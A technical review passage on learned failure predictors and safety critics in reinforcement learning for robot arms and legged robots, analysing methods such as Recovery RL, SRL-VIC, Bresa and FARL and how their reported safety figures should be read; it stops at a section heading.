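# Learned failure predictors in reinforcement learning on robot arms and legged robots

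## How a learned failure predictor guards a robot during training

A learned failure predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that estimates whether a robot is heading for a fall, a collision, a spill or some other damage. Researchers train these models to protect robots that learn by trial and error. The predictor checks each movement before the motors carry it out, and if the estimated danger is too high, another controller takes over. Because the predictor learns from examples, it makes mistakes, which can break parts and take up the time of whoever has to fix the problem.

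Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. At each time step, the robot measures its state, which may include joint angles, camera images and contact forces. A policy is a function that maps this state to an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. Engineers define a reward, a number that scores the result. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until success, failure or a time limit. The policy being trained is called the task policy.

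A reinforcement learning system can improve only by exploring, which means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that the system does not understand the consequences of these actions well. A bad guess does no physical damage in a simulator, but on hardware an untrained policy sends near-random commands to motors that may be strong enough to drive a gripper through a table-top object or throw a walking robot on its side. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a legged research robot, says that learning on hardware requires that random exploration not compromise the robot's integrity.

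Failures also stop the learning. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, argued that the bottleneck in many real-world tasks is the waiting: data collection ceases until somebody performs a human reset, restoring the robot or the scene by hand. Even failures that break nothing use up robot time. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, logged a low-cost arm that moved a cube back and forth between a table and a tray. In a ten-minute pilot session, failed attempts took 242 of the 434 seconds for which the policies were running. (Those policies were frozen, so the figure measures the price of practice and says nothing about learning.)

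In many laboratories, a person watches the robot during training and takes over when a failure looks likely. Liu (2026) notes in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that fatigue, reaction delay and cost limit how long and at what scale such training can run. A failure predictor is meant to automate part of that person's job.

### From a failure signal to a safety critic

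Engineers first decide what counts as a violation and write it as a signal c, which equals 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else. In a simulator, a program can compute c from the exact positions of all objects. On a real robot, someone has to build a detector. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a study in which a Franka research arm was trained to insert a USB connector, lists force thresholds, keep-out regions and failure annotations as sources for the signal. If the detector misses a kind of damage, the predictor never learns about it, and the study's violation count leaves it out too.

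The signal c marks the crash itself, which is too late to be of use. A safety critic turns it into a warning. It is a failure predictor trained as a value function: for a state s and a proposed action a, it estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. Its defining equation is recursive:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, E is the average over what may happen next, and γ_risk is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In a violating state c is 1, so the second term vanishes and the score is 1. In any other state the score is the expected score one step later, multiplied by γ_risk. The factor (1 − c) reflects the assumption that the episode ends at the violation. During training, the algorithm uses recorded transitions to move the network's output for the left side towards the value of the right side, so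 the score of 1 at a violation spreads backwards, step by step, to the actions that led to it.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained its critic this way, and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used the same equation in experiments that included a physical surgical robot. Both trained the critic on the actions the robot actually executes, including interventions, so the score measures the risk that remains after later interventions. Srinivasan and colleagues did this because, in data from reckless early policies, even a cautious action would look dangerous, since a reckless one usually followed it.

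A critic cannot learn what precedes a violation without examples of violations. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) state that a robot that starts with no data must therefore fail a few times. For this reason, hardware studies often begin with failures that a script or a human operator causes on purpose.

### Penalty and switch

Researchers usually state the goal as a constrained problem: among all policies whose expected cost stays within a limit d, find the one with the highest expected reward. With J_R for expected reward and J_C for the expected, discounted sum of c, that reads

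maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

One way to use the critic is to build this constraint into training. The standard technique, named after Lagrange, folds the limit into the objective through a multiplier λ:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[Q_reward(s, a) − λ · (Q_risk(s, a) − d)]

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the algorithm penalizes risk. When the estimated risk exceeds d, the algorithm raises λ, and later updates push the policy harder towards low-risk actions. When the estimate drops below d, the algorithm lowers λ. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in this method. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a risk estimate must be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed number. A small error near that limit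 can move λ in the wrong direction.

A more basic limitation is that the penalty only changes what the policy tends to propose after future updates, so it doesn't protect the robot from an unsafe action the policy has just proposed.

The other use of the critic is as a switch. Before each step the system computes the score of the proposed action and compares it with a threshold ε_risk:

if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε_risk, execute a_task; otherwise execute a_rec

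The replacement action a_rec may come from a learned recovery policy or from a hand-coded fallback (a controller, limit or scripted motion). The trigger, which is the rule that decides when control passes, may also be learned or set by hand. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their recovery policy to find actions with a low critic score. This makes efficient use of the critic, but the recovery policy and the trigger then depend on the same network, so an error in it can make both fail.

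Some systems have no separate recovery policy. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several actions from the task policy, discard those the critic scores above the risk threshold, and choose among the rest. If every action is above the threshold, the robot executes the one with the lowest score. Bharadhwaj and colleagues resample up to 100 times to find an action below the threshold. Both groups also include the critic in the training objective, so a system can penalize risky actions as well as reject them.

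Overriding the task policy complicates its training, because the robot executes a different action from the one the policy proposed. If the algorithm stores only the executed action, the task policy gets no feedback on the action it proposed and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one, as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, their system rarely completed a simulated task in which a gripper had to pull one block out from among others.

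### How early the alarm can come

The discount factor and the threshold together determine how long before a violation a switch can happen. Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.55 and ε_risk to 0.05 for their image-based obstacle task on the surgical robot. If a violation is certain to happen in exactly k steps, applying the equation k times gives a score of 0.55^k. If the violation has a 50% chance of happening, the score is half that.

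| Steps until the violation | Score if certain | Score at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.303 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.0503 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

A perfect critic with these settings raises the alarm at most five steps before a failure. Its output five steps ahead exceeds the threshold by only 0.0003, a margin too small for any trained network to resolve reliably. At even odds, the warning is at most three steps. On an arm that runs at 10 steps per second, as Shithil and Liu's does, five steps would be half a second.

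Engineers can get earlier warning by raising the discount factor, γ_risk. At 0.9, with the same threshold, a violation that is certain to happen would trigger the switch 28 steps ahead. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics for simulated navigation tasks, they found that too high a discount factor spread the predicted risk across the whole space, making safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. Their settings for the simulated tasks give between two and eight steps of warning before a certain violation.

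The choice of threshold involves a similar trade-off. Srinivasan and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated world with a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The agent took the longer route around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

### Three kinds of error

A missed alarm is a violation that occurs in a situation the predictor rated safe. A failed rescue is a violation that occurs after the alarm, while the recovery behaviour is in control. A false alarm is an intervention when the task policy would not have caused a violation.

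Late alarms make it harder to tell missed alarms from failed rescues, and so to know which part to repair. Suppose an arm is moving so fast that it needs six steps to stop. With the settings above, even a perfect critic raises the alarm only five steps before impact. The recovery policy brakes, but the arm still hits the obstacle. Because the recovery policy was in control at impact, the collision is counted as a failed rescue, though no recovery policy could have prevented it. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their breakdown assigns late detections to the recovery policy, and the same will happen in any study that sorts violations by which controller was acting. A high share of failed rescues is therefore weak evidence that the predictor was good.

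False alarms are even harder to count, because once the recovery behaviour has taken over, nobody can observe what the task policy would have done. Researchers can rewind a simulator and play the rejected action, but they cannot return a physical robot to exactly the same state. Shithil and Liu partly address this by scoring their critic separately from the training runs, reporting what share of unsafe trajectories it flags and what share of safe ones it lets pass. Papers more often report the intervention share, the fraction of time steps in which the recovery policy or fallback is in control. This figure counts justified and needless interventions together.

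Needless interventions hinder training because a robot that is always being rescued learns little. Eysenbach and colleagues compared several ways of combining the predictions of an ensemble, a set of critics trained from different starting points. In a small simulated grid world, the agent explored efficiently only under the most permissive rule. Under the cautious rules, it never solved the task when thresholds were high.

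### Why training might produce more missed alarms

A failure predictor may become less reliable as the robot gathers data, even though more data should improve it. Training steers the task policy towards actions that earn reward and pass the predictor's check, including actions it has wrongly rated safe.

When a policy picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, it tends to pick one whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, with equal chance. The critic is right on average, but at least one of the two estimates is 0.05 three times out of four. The estimate for the chosen action therefore averages 0.075, while its true risk is still 0.10. With ten actions, that average falls almost to 0.05, so a wider search for a low estimate makes the error larger.

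Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify this effect as a key cause of violations during training. They compared the critics' estimates with the actual costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for two established constrained algorithms, and found the estimates consistently and significantly too low. The recursive equation worsens the problem, because an estimate that is too low becomes the training target for the actions before it. Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation in an off-policy method, which reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. Robot learning relies heavily on such reuse because fresh data are hard to collect. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still describes the problem as typical of off-policy methods that use a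 Lagrange multiplier.

None of this evidence comes from physical robots, and most of it concerns the penalty, where the policy directly minimises the critic's score. A pure switch gives the policy a weaker incentive to exploit the critic's errors. The task policy isn't trained to lower the score, but proposals that trip the switch tend to end in a detour with less reward, while proposals the critic misses do not. On a real robot, a missed alarm ends in a violation with the label c = 1, which is exactly the example the critic lacked. The critic's errors therefore get corrected, after at least one accident each, if it keeps learning during the run, but not if engineers freeze it beforehand. Exploitation here means that missed alarms become more common because training rewards the behaviour that produces them, and only measurements can show whether this happens on hardware.

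Designers can also bias the critic towards pessimism. Wu and colleagues add a margin that grows with the disagreement within an ensemble of critics. Bharadhwaj and colleagues change the training loss so that the critic overestimates the risk of the actions the current policy prefers. Both methods reduce missed alarms but cause more false ones.

### Early work in simulation

The idea of pairing a learned danger estimate with a second controller predates deep reinforcement learning. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2008 proposal by Alexander Hans and others to learn a "safety function" from data for an industrial plant, with a backup policy to bring the plant out of a critical state.

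*Leave no Trace* (2017) tested a version of this approach using only simulated robots. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a reset policy alongside the task policy to return the robot to its starting position. The reset policy's value function served as the failure predictor. If it predicted that the robot was unlikely to return successfully after a proposed action, the reset policy took control. In a puck-pushing task, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a runner on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. The researchers acknowledge that an imperfect reset policy may miss dangerous states early in training.

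*Learning to be Safe* used the safety critic described above to predict whether the robot would fail, instead of whether it could get back. In its experiments, which were also simulated, a four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell in around 5 per cent of cases during training, and roughly three times as often when trained without a critic. The paper also proves that every policy met during training stays within the risk threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is already correct and that the pre-training data cover every situation the robot will later meet. Neither assumption holds for a robot that explores. The conservative critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, also tested only in simulation, cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods.

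Some methods are still tested only in simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces falls for a simulated Go1 quadruped and leaves tests on the physical robot to future work. The paper says its method does not replace human supervision or emergency stops.

On a physical robot, violations may drop for reasons other than a good predictor. To judge any hardware study, readers therefore need to know which violations remained and whether they kept occurring as the task policy improved; how often the predictor missed failures or raised false alarms; and what people and scripts did, from staging the first failures to resetting the scene and limiting the motors. This last part is easy to overlook because much of the protection may come from the design of the experiment. *The Open Ant*, for example, has its robot walk back and forth to stay within the camera's view, which lets it learn without frequent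 human intervention, whatever algorithm it runs.

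## Safety critics on a surgical robot and in contact tasks

Recovery RL, the switching method described above, first appeared in 2020 and was published in a robotics journal in 2021. The article by Thananjeyan and colleagues has 210 citations in Scopus, and later studies on quadrupeds and other arms use the method as a baseline. Its physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. The kit is expensive and has delicate arms moved by cables. The cables make the arms imprecise, so the same command does not always bring the instrument tip to the same place.

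### Staged failures and online updates

Before the robot began to explore, the team deliberately recorded failures by placing the instrument tip at random positions and guiding it towards the nearest obstacle. They collected 6,000 transitions, of which 649 contained a violation. Such recordings don't require successful attempts at the task, and a person can keep the failures mild. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of gently tipping over a glass so that the robot can learn from that instead of from knocking it off the table.

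The critic and the recovery policy trained on these recordings for 10,000 update steps. Once the task policy started exploring, the algorithm updated both after every time step, using the staged failures and the new experience. It also trained two copies of the critic and used the higher of their risk estimates to guard against underestimating the risk.

The task policy's training records contain the action it proposed, even when the robot executed another. As the critic changes, the robot may execute a proposal in one episode and replace the same proposal in the next, so the effect of a proposed action can change during training. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue informally that learning still works if the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed after pre-training, but in their experiments both keep changing.

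In the simulated block-extraction task, performance fell sharply when the researchers left out pre-training, but much less when they kept it and switched off the later updates. They normally supplied 20,000 recorded transitions, but 1,000 were enough. These results suggest that most of the protection in that task came from the staged failures, and that accidents during training added little. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on the physical robot.

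### Two tasks on the da Vinci

In the main experiment, the robot had to bring its instrument tip within 2 mm of a target, from either of two starting positions, without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. A collision ended the episode. The policies received only an overhead colour image, reduced to 48 by 64 pixels. The team ran each method three times and compared Recovery RL with a policy that ignored collisions and with a policy trained using the Lagrange penalty and a critic pre-trained on the same staged failures.

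Recovery RL succeeded more often and had fewer violations than both the penalized policy and the policy that ignored collisions, which never made progress from the harder starting position. Since the penalized policy had the same kind of critic, the result favours using a critic to switch policies over using it as a penalty. It does not show how Recovery RL compares on the robot with other ways of blocking actions, such as the resampling filter of Srinivasan and colleagues, which was tested against it only in simulation.

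The headline figure is that Recovery RL traded off successes and violations three times more efficiently than the next best method. The measure behind it is

(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1)

where the added ones avoid division by zero. Suppose a baseline has 29 successes and 29 violations, which gives a ratio of 1. A method with 89 successes and 29 violations has a ratio of 3, and so does a method with 29 successes and 9 violations. The first of these hit things exactly as often as the baseline. A robot that never moves scores 1, level with the baseline. The ratio also tends to rise the longer a run continues, because a policy that has solved the task keeps adding successes. And it leaves out the 649 staged violations, which happened before the count began.

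On the da Vinci, both parts of the ratio improved, but the factor of three doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer collisions. The paper plots the running totals as curves and doesn't give final counts.

The other hardware task replaced the obstacles with an invisible keep-out zone in the middle of the workspace. This was the only physical experiment in the 2020 preprint, where Thananjeyan and colleagues reported a twelvefold advantage in the same ratio. Pre-training for this task needed 10,000 transitions, which took about three hours to collect. Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the two alternatives.

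### Where the violations came from

Thananjeyan and colleagues also report what share of Recovery RL's violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. A higher share suggests that more of the violations came from failed recoveries and fewer from the safety critic missing the danger. They tested two kinds of recovery policy, one trained to find actions with a low risk score and one that plans with a world model (a learned simulator of what the next action will do). They ran only the first kind on the da Vinci.

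| Task | Input | Share, trained directly | Share, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (simulation) | Position | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Block extraction (simulation) | Numerical state | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Block extraction with moving obstacle (simulation) | Numerical state | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Navigation 1 (simulation, almost no violations) | Position | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Image maze (simulation) | Camera image | 0.19 | 0.17 |
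| Obstacle avoidance (physical da Vinci) | Camera image | 0.00 | not run |

On the physical robot the share was 0.000 in all three runs. Every violation was therefore a missed alarm.

In three of the six tasks that had any violations, all of them simulated, the recovery policy was already active in more than 80% of the violations. The article's main text nevertheless says that this policy was already active "in most tasks" when violations occurred, and calls this encouraging because a critic that predicts violations could at least summon a human supervisor. On the da Vinci, the critic would not have alerted a supervisor before any of the collisions. The caption to the breakdown is more cautious than the main text and names the quality of the critic as the bottleneck in the image-based tasks.

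The critic worked some of the time. On the project's website, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe the recovery policy keeping the da Vinci away from obstacles early in training, before the task policy had learned to avoid them. But they don't report how often the recovery policy intervened on the robot or how often the critic raised false alarms, so the fraction of dangerous approaches the critic caught is unknown.

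Late warning probably does not explain the misses. The da Vinci settings allow up to five steps of warning. With the settings for the simulated maze (a discount factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15), a perfect critic raises the alarm only two steps before a violation, but the recovery policy was in control for 94 per cent of the violations there. The image-based critics had more warning time in theory and still missed more.

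An action that is certain to cause a collision on the next step should score 0.55, eleven times the threshold of 0.05. If the da Vinci's collisions were foreseeable, the critic's score just before each one was therefore too low by at least a factor of eleven. Some of the collisions may not have been foreseeable. Under these settings, even a perfect critic would allow a movement with up to a 9 per cent chance of immediate collision, since 0.09 × 0.55 is about 0.05. On an arm with imprecise cables, a run of such movements would produce some collisions even if every score were correct.

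The simulated image maze suggests that vision was the larger problem. It has no cables, yet the recovery policy was still inactive for more than 80 per cent of the violations there. Small images show little detail. If the camera's view of the da Vinci were 10 cm wide, each of the 64 columns would cover about 1.6 mm, and an instrument about to touch an obstacle would look much like one passing safely beside it. However, the two mazes had different walls, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of using images instead of positions.

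### A neural network decided what counted as a collision

On the obstacle task, the violation signal c came from a neural network classifier, trained to detect collisions from the robot's electrical current readings and joint positions. Current readings can reveal a collision because a motor draws a different current when something blocks the arm. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe the classifier in one sentence and give no error rate.

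If the classifier fails to detect a touch, as any detector sometimes will, that touch is missing from both the violation count and the critic's training data. False detections also distort the breakdown. If the classifier reports a collision when the arm is moving freely, the episode ends and the count goes up by one. Nothing in the camera image could have predicted that event, so it would normally appear in the breakdown as a missed alarm. False detections could therefore push the share towards zero even if the critic were good.

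The classifier can't be the whole explanation, because the keep-out task didn't use it. There the software compared the robot's estimate of its position with the boundaries of the zone, and the 2020 preprint by Thananjeyan and colleagues gives the same share, 0.000. These labels could also be wrong, because the cables can make the position estimate slightly off, an effect the researchers say they ignored. The zone was also invisible, so the critic had to learn the boundary entirely from recorded crossings.

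The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute counts because all the methods used the same detector. However, a method that touches obstacles lightly would still appear better than it is.

### A force-based critic behind a soft controller

Obstacle avoidance is easy for a safety critic in one respect, because any touch counts as a failure. But many useful jobs require touch. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls a task contact-rich if the robot can only complete it through sustained, changing contact, as in grinding a surface or fitting a peg into a hole. In these tasks, a violation has to be defined as too much force, and the critic has to tell a necessary push from a harmful one.

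*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) adapted Recovery RL to such a task. A Franka arm without a camera pushed a peg 30 mm wide through a maze channel 50 mm wide, finding its way by touch and shoving loose obstacles aside. The intended application was laying electric cables inside walls. The critic and the recovery policy received six force and torque measurements from the end of the arm. The task policy also received the position, which the researchers withheld from the critic so that it could not memorize where the walls were.

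All the learning took place in simulation. A script generated the staged failures by moving a simulated arm in a random direction from one of six points in the maze until it had produced 40,018 transitions. Only 185 of these (under 0.5%) contained a violation, compared with nearly 11% in the da Vinci recordings.

A variable impedance controller runs below the critic and makes the arm behave like a damped spring. When a wall stops the arm short of its commanded position, the arm presses on the wall with a force equal to the remaining distance times the spring's stiffness. At each step the task policy chooses a movement of up to 3 cm along each axis and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre, so it can keep the arm soft near walls and stiffen it to push obstacles away.

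On the physical arm, the policy first completed four of five trials and got stuck at a turn in the other. After the researchers retrained it in simulation with noise added to the sensor readings, it completed six of six. It also coped with moved walls and with piles of bolts in place of the simulated balls, but it failed to find the exit in one maze with a new shape. The arm did not exceed the force limit in any of the hardware failures the researchers describe.

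The critic may have contributed little to that result. A 3 cm push straight into a wall builds up a steady force of 0.03 m × 300 N/m = 9 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 30 newtons at the highest. A fast impact or a diagonal push can exceed these values, but the controller's limits alone keep most contacts moderate. In simulation, the version fixed at the lowest stiffness had the fewest violations, but it was too weak to get past the obstacles. The full system did best overall, and variable stiffness without a critic came second, ahead of both versions that combined a critic with a fixed stiffness. Adding the critic to variable stiffness further reduced violations in simulation, but no version without the critic ran on the physical arm.

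The settings raise a further doubt about how much the critic predicted. Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.7. Under the recursive equation, a state that is not yet a violation can score at most 0.65, so a perfect critic would never trigger the recovery policy. If their software assigns the violation to the action that causes it, instead of to the state that follows, that action scores 1 and the alarm comes one step ahead. Either way, the critic could do little more than check the next push. In the researchers' own test of 200 random movements, the risk score rose with the stiffness, the size of the movement and the force already present, which fits this reading.

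An engineered controller can limit contact forces on hardware without a learned predictor. In *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022) trained a policy to wipe a whiteboard. Their software uses measurements at the joints to estimate whether something is pressing against the arm, and if so, it switches to a more yielding controller. In one demonstration, an unfamiliar object on the board led the policy to swing the arm into a plastic bottle. The baseline controller pressed nearly three times as hard as theirs and visibly dented the bottle.

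### Checking a movement while it is under way

In Recovery RL and SRL-VIC, the critic approves a whole movement before it starts, but a lot can change over a 3 cm movement inside a maze. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) moves the check into the fast control loop. The task policy still chooses a movement, but the controller divides it into small steps and the critic scores each one. If a score exceeds the threshold, the controller abandons the rest of the movement and the recovery policy chooses the next movement. *Bresa* compares this to a spinal reflex, which acts before the brain has responded.

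In the fast loop, the critic receives mostly tiny movements, and a critic pre-trained on movements of all sizes gave poor estimates for them. The team therefore filled the staged data with small movements. They also collected 6,034 violations in 50,000 simulated transitions (12 per cent), far more than for SRL-VIC. In a simpler simulated task, they kept the share of violations at 5 per cent or more, because below that the critic had too few examples to learn from. The share in the SRL-VIC data was a tenth of that minimum.

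Bresa also reverses Recovery RL's rule about which action to record. It trains on the movement the arm actually made, because an interrupted movement covers only part of the intended distance, and crediting the full proposal with the result hurt learning in preliminary tests. The two findings conflict only partly, because Recovery RL replaces the proposal entirely with another policy's action, while an interruption in Bresa often leaves a shortened version of the same movement. Both groups based their choice on simulated experiments, so it is still unclear which rule is better for a robot that learns on hardware.

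In the simulated maze, with a force limit of 30 newtons, Bresa averaged 165.6 violations in 500 training episodes, 39 per cent fewer than the 271.1 under the older scheme, which checked once per movement. A third of Bresa's episodes still ended in excessive force. Successes rose from 10.5 to 81.6, so the ratio of successes to violations rose about twelvefold, which greatly overstates the gain in safety.

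A separate simulation supports the explanation that a movement can become dangerous after it has been approved. The researchers added random drift to a point moving among obstacles. Bresa's advantage in the ratio was 292 per cent at the lowest level of drift, and 750 and 656 per cent at the two higher levels.

Zhang and colleagues took the best of twelve training runs, continued it in simulation, and transferred the resulting policy to a Franka arm without further learning. The policy completed all ten hardware runs without violations, including runs with added obstacles and one in which a person pushed the arm with a stick. The plotted path of the run with the push includes a recovery action, so the switch operated on the physical robot. The team did not repeat the push with the critic turned off, so it is unknown whether the switch prevented a violation.

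Ten runs are also too few to measure a low failure rate. The best simulated policy had 2 violations in 200 test runs. At that rate, a set of ten runs would have no violations about 90 per cent of the time. Zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

### Later contact controllers

Some more recent work on contact safety uses no safety critic. *OmniVIC* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to set the stiffness of a physical Franka arm as it closes drawers and pushes objects. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) applies a similar idea in simulation and updates the stiffness about every half second. To protect against excessive force, it ends the trial after three consecutive readings above a hand-set limit of 30 newtons.

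Requiring three readings to count a violation filters out sensor noise, but it also leaves out hard knocks that last only one or two readings. Zhang and colleagues list such short impact peaks among the forces that damage tools and workpieces, and recommend limiting how fast a force rises as well as its size.

*ContactRL* (2025), a study of robots that make contact with people, points out that adjustable stiffness does not guarantee a maximum force and that its effect depends on how firmly a person's hand resists. The system adds a shield, a calculated safety limit that overrides the learned policy when necessary. The study reports that forces stayed within consistent bounds across different objects, poses and participants without retuning.

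## Predictors trained in advance for online learning on robot arms

Recovery RL kept training its critic while the da Vinci robot explored. Two studies from 2026 instead train the failure predictor and the recovery policy before exploration starts, then let only the task policy learn on a physical Franka arm. The predictor can block dangerous actions from the first episode, and engineers can test it before relying on it. But if a frozen predictor fails to flag a dangerous situation once, it will fail again whenever the robot returns to that situation.

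### A world model that looks a few steps ahead

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents FARL, a method for robots that have learned a task from demonstrations and then improve by trial and error. It aims to reduce failures that a person has to fix, such as spilled water, broken glass or an object pushed out of reach.

The team records three kinds of demonstration before online learning starts. It trains the task policy on task demonstrations, which show the job being done. It trains the recovery policy on recovery demonstrations, which begin close to a failure and lead away from it. Failure demonstrations continue into the failure, and the team uses them together with the task demonstrations to train a world model.

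Before each action, the system uses the world model to play the task policy forward. An encoder compresses the current observation into an internal state z. A second network predicts the next internal state from z and the proposed action. A decoder turns that prediction back into an observation, from which the task policy picks its next action, and the loop repeats for H steps. At every step a violation output C estimates whether the predicted state and action count as a failure, and the system adds up the estimates:

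C_H = sum from i = t to t + H of γ_risk^(i − t) · C(z_i, a_i)

If C_H exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Li and colleagues do not report H or the threshold, so readers cannot work out how early the warning comes. The robot makes about five decisions a second, so each extra step of look-ahead adds about 0.2 seconds of warning.

A frozen safety critic's scores apply to the policy behind the recordings, so they go out of date as the task policy changes. FARL avoids this problem because its world model, though also frozen, simulates what the current task policy would do. However, the model's predictions may be wrong in situations the recordings don't cover, and FARL has no measure of uncertainty that would reveal this.

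The switch also affects how the task policy learns. FARL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which assumes that the current policy produced the training data. When the recovery policy acts, FARL stores the recovery action, and PPO treats it as the task policy's own. According to *SafeExplorer*, this kind of mismatch biases every update towards the recovery policy's behaviour. *SafeExplorer* leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update, but its proof assumes a trigger that depends only on the robot's state. FARL's trigger also depends on the proposed action, so the method would need to be adapted.

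Some of that bias may help, since a task policy that copies successful rescues needs fewer of them. *SafeExplorer* deliberately trains its task policy to copy rescues, but only those that worked. This filter, which FARL lacks, matters because rescues can fail. For SafeExplorer's simulated four-legged Ant, 8.7 per cent of interventions ended in a fall.

### Fifty episodes on a Franka arm

Li and colleagues tested FARL on three physical tasks:

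- In Fragile Push Wall, the arm pushes an object to a target behind a wall, and any collision with the wall counts as a failure. The object only stands in for a fragile one.
- In Disturbed Push, it pushes an object to a target while a person moves a decorative flower around as an obstacle.
- In Bounded Soccer, it kicks a ball towards a target on uneven turf, and fails if the ball rolls out of bounds.

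For each task, an operator spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the arm by remote control to record 40 to 80 trajectories of each demonstration type. Training then ran for 50 episodes, once with FARL and once with the same learning algorithm without the switch. Li and colleagues state on the project's website that both began from the same pre-trained policy and explored with the same amount of random noise.

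FARL reduced failures by 73.1 per cent on average in the hardware runs. The article's figure for these runs counts failing state-action pairs, meaning time steps in a failure state, but the website labels the same comparison as the number of failures. If the figure counts time steps, an object that rests against the wall for two seconds adds ten to the total and a brief knock adds one, so the reduction could mean fewer collisions, shorter ones or both. The simulated results count failing episodes, so the hardware and simulated reductions are not comparable.

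This total excludes the failures staged to train the predictor. The team staged 40 to 80 per task, while a baseline that failed in every episode would have had 50 failing episodes per task. In a run this short, FARL therefore probably caused at least about as many physical failures as it prevented. Staging failures can still be worthwhile, because an operator can keep them gentle and the same recordings could help prevent failures in a much longer run.

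The study's other main result is an 11.3 per cent rise in performance. The returns (total reward per episode) before and after training explain this figure.

| Task | Without FARL, before | Without FARL, after | FARL, before | FARL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Push Wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Disturbed Push | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Bounded Soccer | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

The 11.3 per cent is FARL's average gain over its own starting scores. By the same calculation, the robot without FARL gained 15.0 per cent. FARL finished ahead in two of the three tasks, but it had started ahead in all three, even though both methods began with the same policy. That early lead may be due to chance, since the standard deviations before training were between 120 and 150, or the recovery policy may already have been helping when the team measured the starting scores. The table contains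 no evidence that the switch seriously harmed learning, and no good evidence that it helped.

Fifty episodes are also an easy test for a frozen predictor, because the task policy has little time to move away from the recorded behaviour and so rarely produces anything very new.

### How many failures remained in a million steps

The longer runs were all in simulation. Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm: pushing a puck within a boundary, hitting a ball into a goal, pushing a fragile object around a wall, and pushing an object past a vase. They collected failure examples by adding noise to the pre-trained policy, so the world model trained on the kinds of failure likely to come up during exploration.

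Over a million steps of online training, FARL had 43.6 per cent fewer failing episodes than the same algorithm without the switch. The team also replaced each of FARL's two safety components in turn. One variant used a Recovery RL critic instead of the world model. The other replaced the trained recovery policy with a planner that searched the world model for a safe action.

| Simulated task | FARL | With a Recovery RL critic | With a planner for recovery |
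|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model gave the biggest advantage in the soccer task, where the critic variant had 92 per cent more failing episodes. Following the current policy step by step may help most there because small differences in a kick matter when the ball rolls. In Obstructed Push the advantage was only 260 episodes, less than the standard deviation of 711 across FARL's runs. The comparison may also understate the critic's performance, because Recovery RL normally keeps updating the critic online and Li and colleagues do not say whether they did.

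In the soccer task, replacing the recovery policy hurt performance more than replacing the world model, so FARL's results there depend at least as much on recorded demonstrations of good recoveries as on prediction.

Even the full system failed often. It had one failing episode per 1,140 steps in the soccer task and one per 295 steps in Fragile Push Wall. At the physical robot's five steps per second, those rates would mean a failure about every four minutes in the first task and every minute in the second, so a person would still have to stay beside the robot.

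Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting policy with three established constrained algorithms, which build the safety limit into training. All three ended with far lower returns than FARL. In the soccer task, for example, the best of the three reached a return of 693, compared with 2,277 for FARL. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show which method had the fewest failures.

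### What the theorem already assumes

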